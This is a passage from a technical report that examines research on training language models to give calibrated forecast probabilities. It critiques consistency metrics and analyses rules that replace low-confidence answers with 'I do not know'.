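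Chandak and colleagues also found better calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (a harder selection of GPQA questions) and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, all without retrieved articles. In an early abstract, they wrote that training reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA. In the later full paper, they make the more careful claim that better calibration can be used to reduce them. The difference matters because a model that lowers its confidence in a false answer from 90% to 10% is better calibrated but has still given the false answer.

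These tests compare OpenForecaster with its untrained version and with other companies' models, so they measure the combined effect of the questions, the articles in the prompts and the reward. Chandak and colleagues compared the three rewards only on their 207 validation questions. They would also need to test the model trained with shifted Brier on the 302 held-out questions to find out whether the accuracy bonus improved the results on that set.

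The gains may also depend on the subject. In the validation set, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.3% on the 20 world news questions, did not change on the 37 sport questions, and fell by about one percentage point on the 30 football questions. These groups are small, but a test made up mostly of sports questions might have shown no improvement in accuracy.

All of these forecasting questions had known outcomes when the researchers ran their tests. A language model wrote each open-ended question from an article reporting what had happened, so the wording can contain information that a real forecaster would lack. For example, the question about which country would face a new 25% US tariff reveals that the United States would announce one. In a live tournament, forecasters submit their probabilities before the events, and the question writers cannot know the outcomes either. Good results in a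 live tournament from a model with a published training reward would be stronger evidence that these skills carry over to real forecasting.

### Consistency of long-range forecasts

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts about 2028 contradict each other, even though the outcomes aren't known yet. Chandak and colleagues used a set of questions about 2028 and ten consistency checks published by Paleka and co-authors. Inconsistency is measured in two ways. The arbitrage measure is based on the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, and the frequentist measure allows for random noise in the forecasts. Lower scores are better on both.

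| Check | Arbitrage, before and after | Frequentist, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two events both happening | 0.016, 0.004 | 0.063, 0.037 |
| An event and its consequence | 0.010, 0.003 | 0.048, 0.029 |
| At least one of two events | 0.022, 0.019 | 0.094, 0.120 |
| An event and its negation | 0.043, 0.063 | 0.198, 0.271 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031, 0.026 | 0.172, 0.165 |

The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one. The averages in its appendix, which are the ones to rely on, show modest improvements of only 15% and 4%, and recalculating them from the ten individual checks gives the same results. Leaving out negation, the check that worsened most, would raise them to only 25% and 9%. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version, still says in its abstract that training improves consistency but gives no figure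 there.

The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add to 100%. Inconsistency on this check rose by 46% on the arbitrage measure and 37% on the frequentist one. This may be because training made the model less likely to give high probabilities, so that it might give 30% to both an event and its opposite. Low probabilities would also leave less room for error on the first two checks in the table, where the model improved. Nearly all the training questions were open-ended, and for many of them low confidence in any single answer is appropriate.

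Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so a total above 100% means the model is overconfident. The shifted Brier model's total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, though still lower than the correctness-only model's.

### Adding abstention with a threshold

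Chandak and colleagues suggest reducing hallucinations after training by replacing an answer with "I do not know" if its stated probability is below 10%. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of rule with an adjustable threshold.

Suppose a calibrated model makes ten forecasts, with confidences of 70%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%. The 10% rule withholds the last four. The table shows the expected results for this model and for a second one that gives the same first six answers but writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence for the other four.

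| Forecasts shown to the user | Answers | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Average shifted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten guesses | 10 | 2.40 | 7.60 | 0.1052 |
| Guesses of at least 5% | 8 | 2.34 | 5.66 | 0.1050 |
| Guesses of at least 10% | 6 | 2.20 | 3.80 | 0.1040 |
| Second model, with four "Unknown" answers | 6 | 2.20 | 3.80 | 0.1040 |

The 10% rule halves the expected number of wrong answers and lowers the expected number of correct ones by 0.2. There is a 19% chance that at least one of the four withheld guesses is right. If a user gains one point for each correct answer and loses a ninth of a point for each wrong one, the rule raises the expected score by about 0.22 points.

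Wu and colleagues set two conditions for a good threshold rule. The answers shown should be right at least as often as the threshold, and the withheld answers should be right less often than the threshold. Both conditions hold here, since the six answers shown are right 37% of the time on average and the four withheld ones 5%. However, the threshold is so low that the model would meet the first condition even if it showed all ten guesses, which are right 24% of the time.

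The rule is only as reliable as the confidence it uses. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the HotpotQA-trained model from Damani and colleagues generated a statement that it lacked the information, then gave a wrong name at 25% confidence. A 10% threshold would not have withheld that answer. Rounding can also make the rule less effective. The rule would not withhold OpenForecaster's wrong guess "Donna Voice", which had a confidence of exactly 10%, and if a model states confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, the rule withholds only answers at 0%.

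The second model in the table has the same scores as the first model with the 10% rule, but its user has fewer choices. Lowering the first model's threshold to 5% restores two guesses and removing it restores all four, while the second model gives the same six names at any threshold of 10% or less. A model that has learned to write "Unknown" may also write it on the wrong questions. If it did so where its best guesses had 20%, 10%, 8% and 6% chances of being correct, it would lose 0.44 expected correct answers instead of 0.20.

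Such a model may still be able to make a useful guess, just as the fine-tuned mathematics model could often have given answers that it failed to write down. A researcher could test this by adding a line to the prompt that requires a name, then checking how often the new answers are correct. If they are correct about as often as the low-confidence guesses of a model trained with the accuracy bonus, training has mainly taught the model to write "Unknown". If they are correct much less often, training has probably also reduced its ability to find answers.
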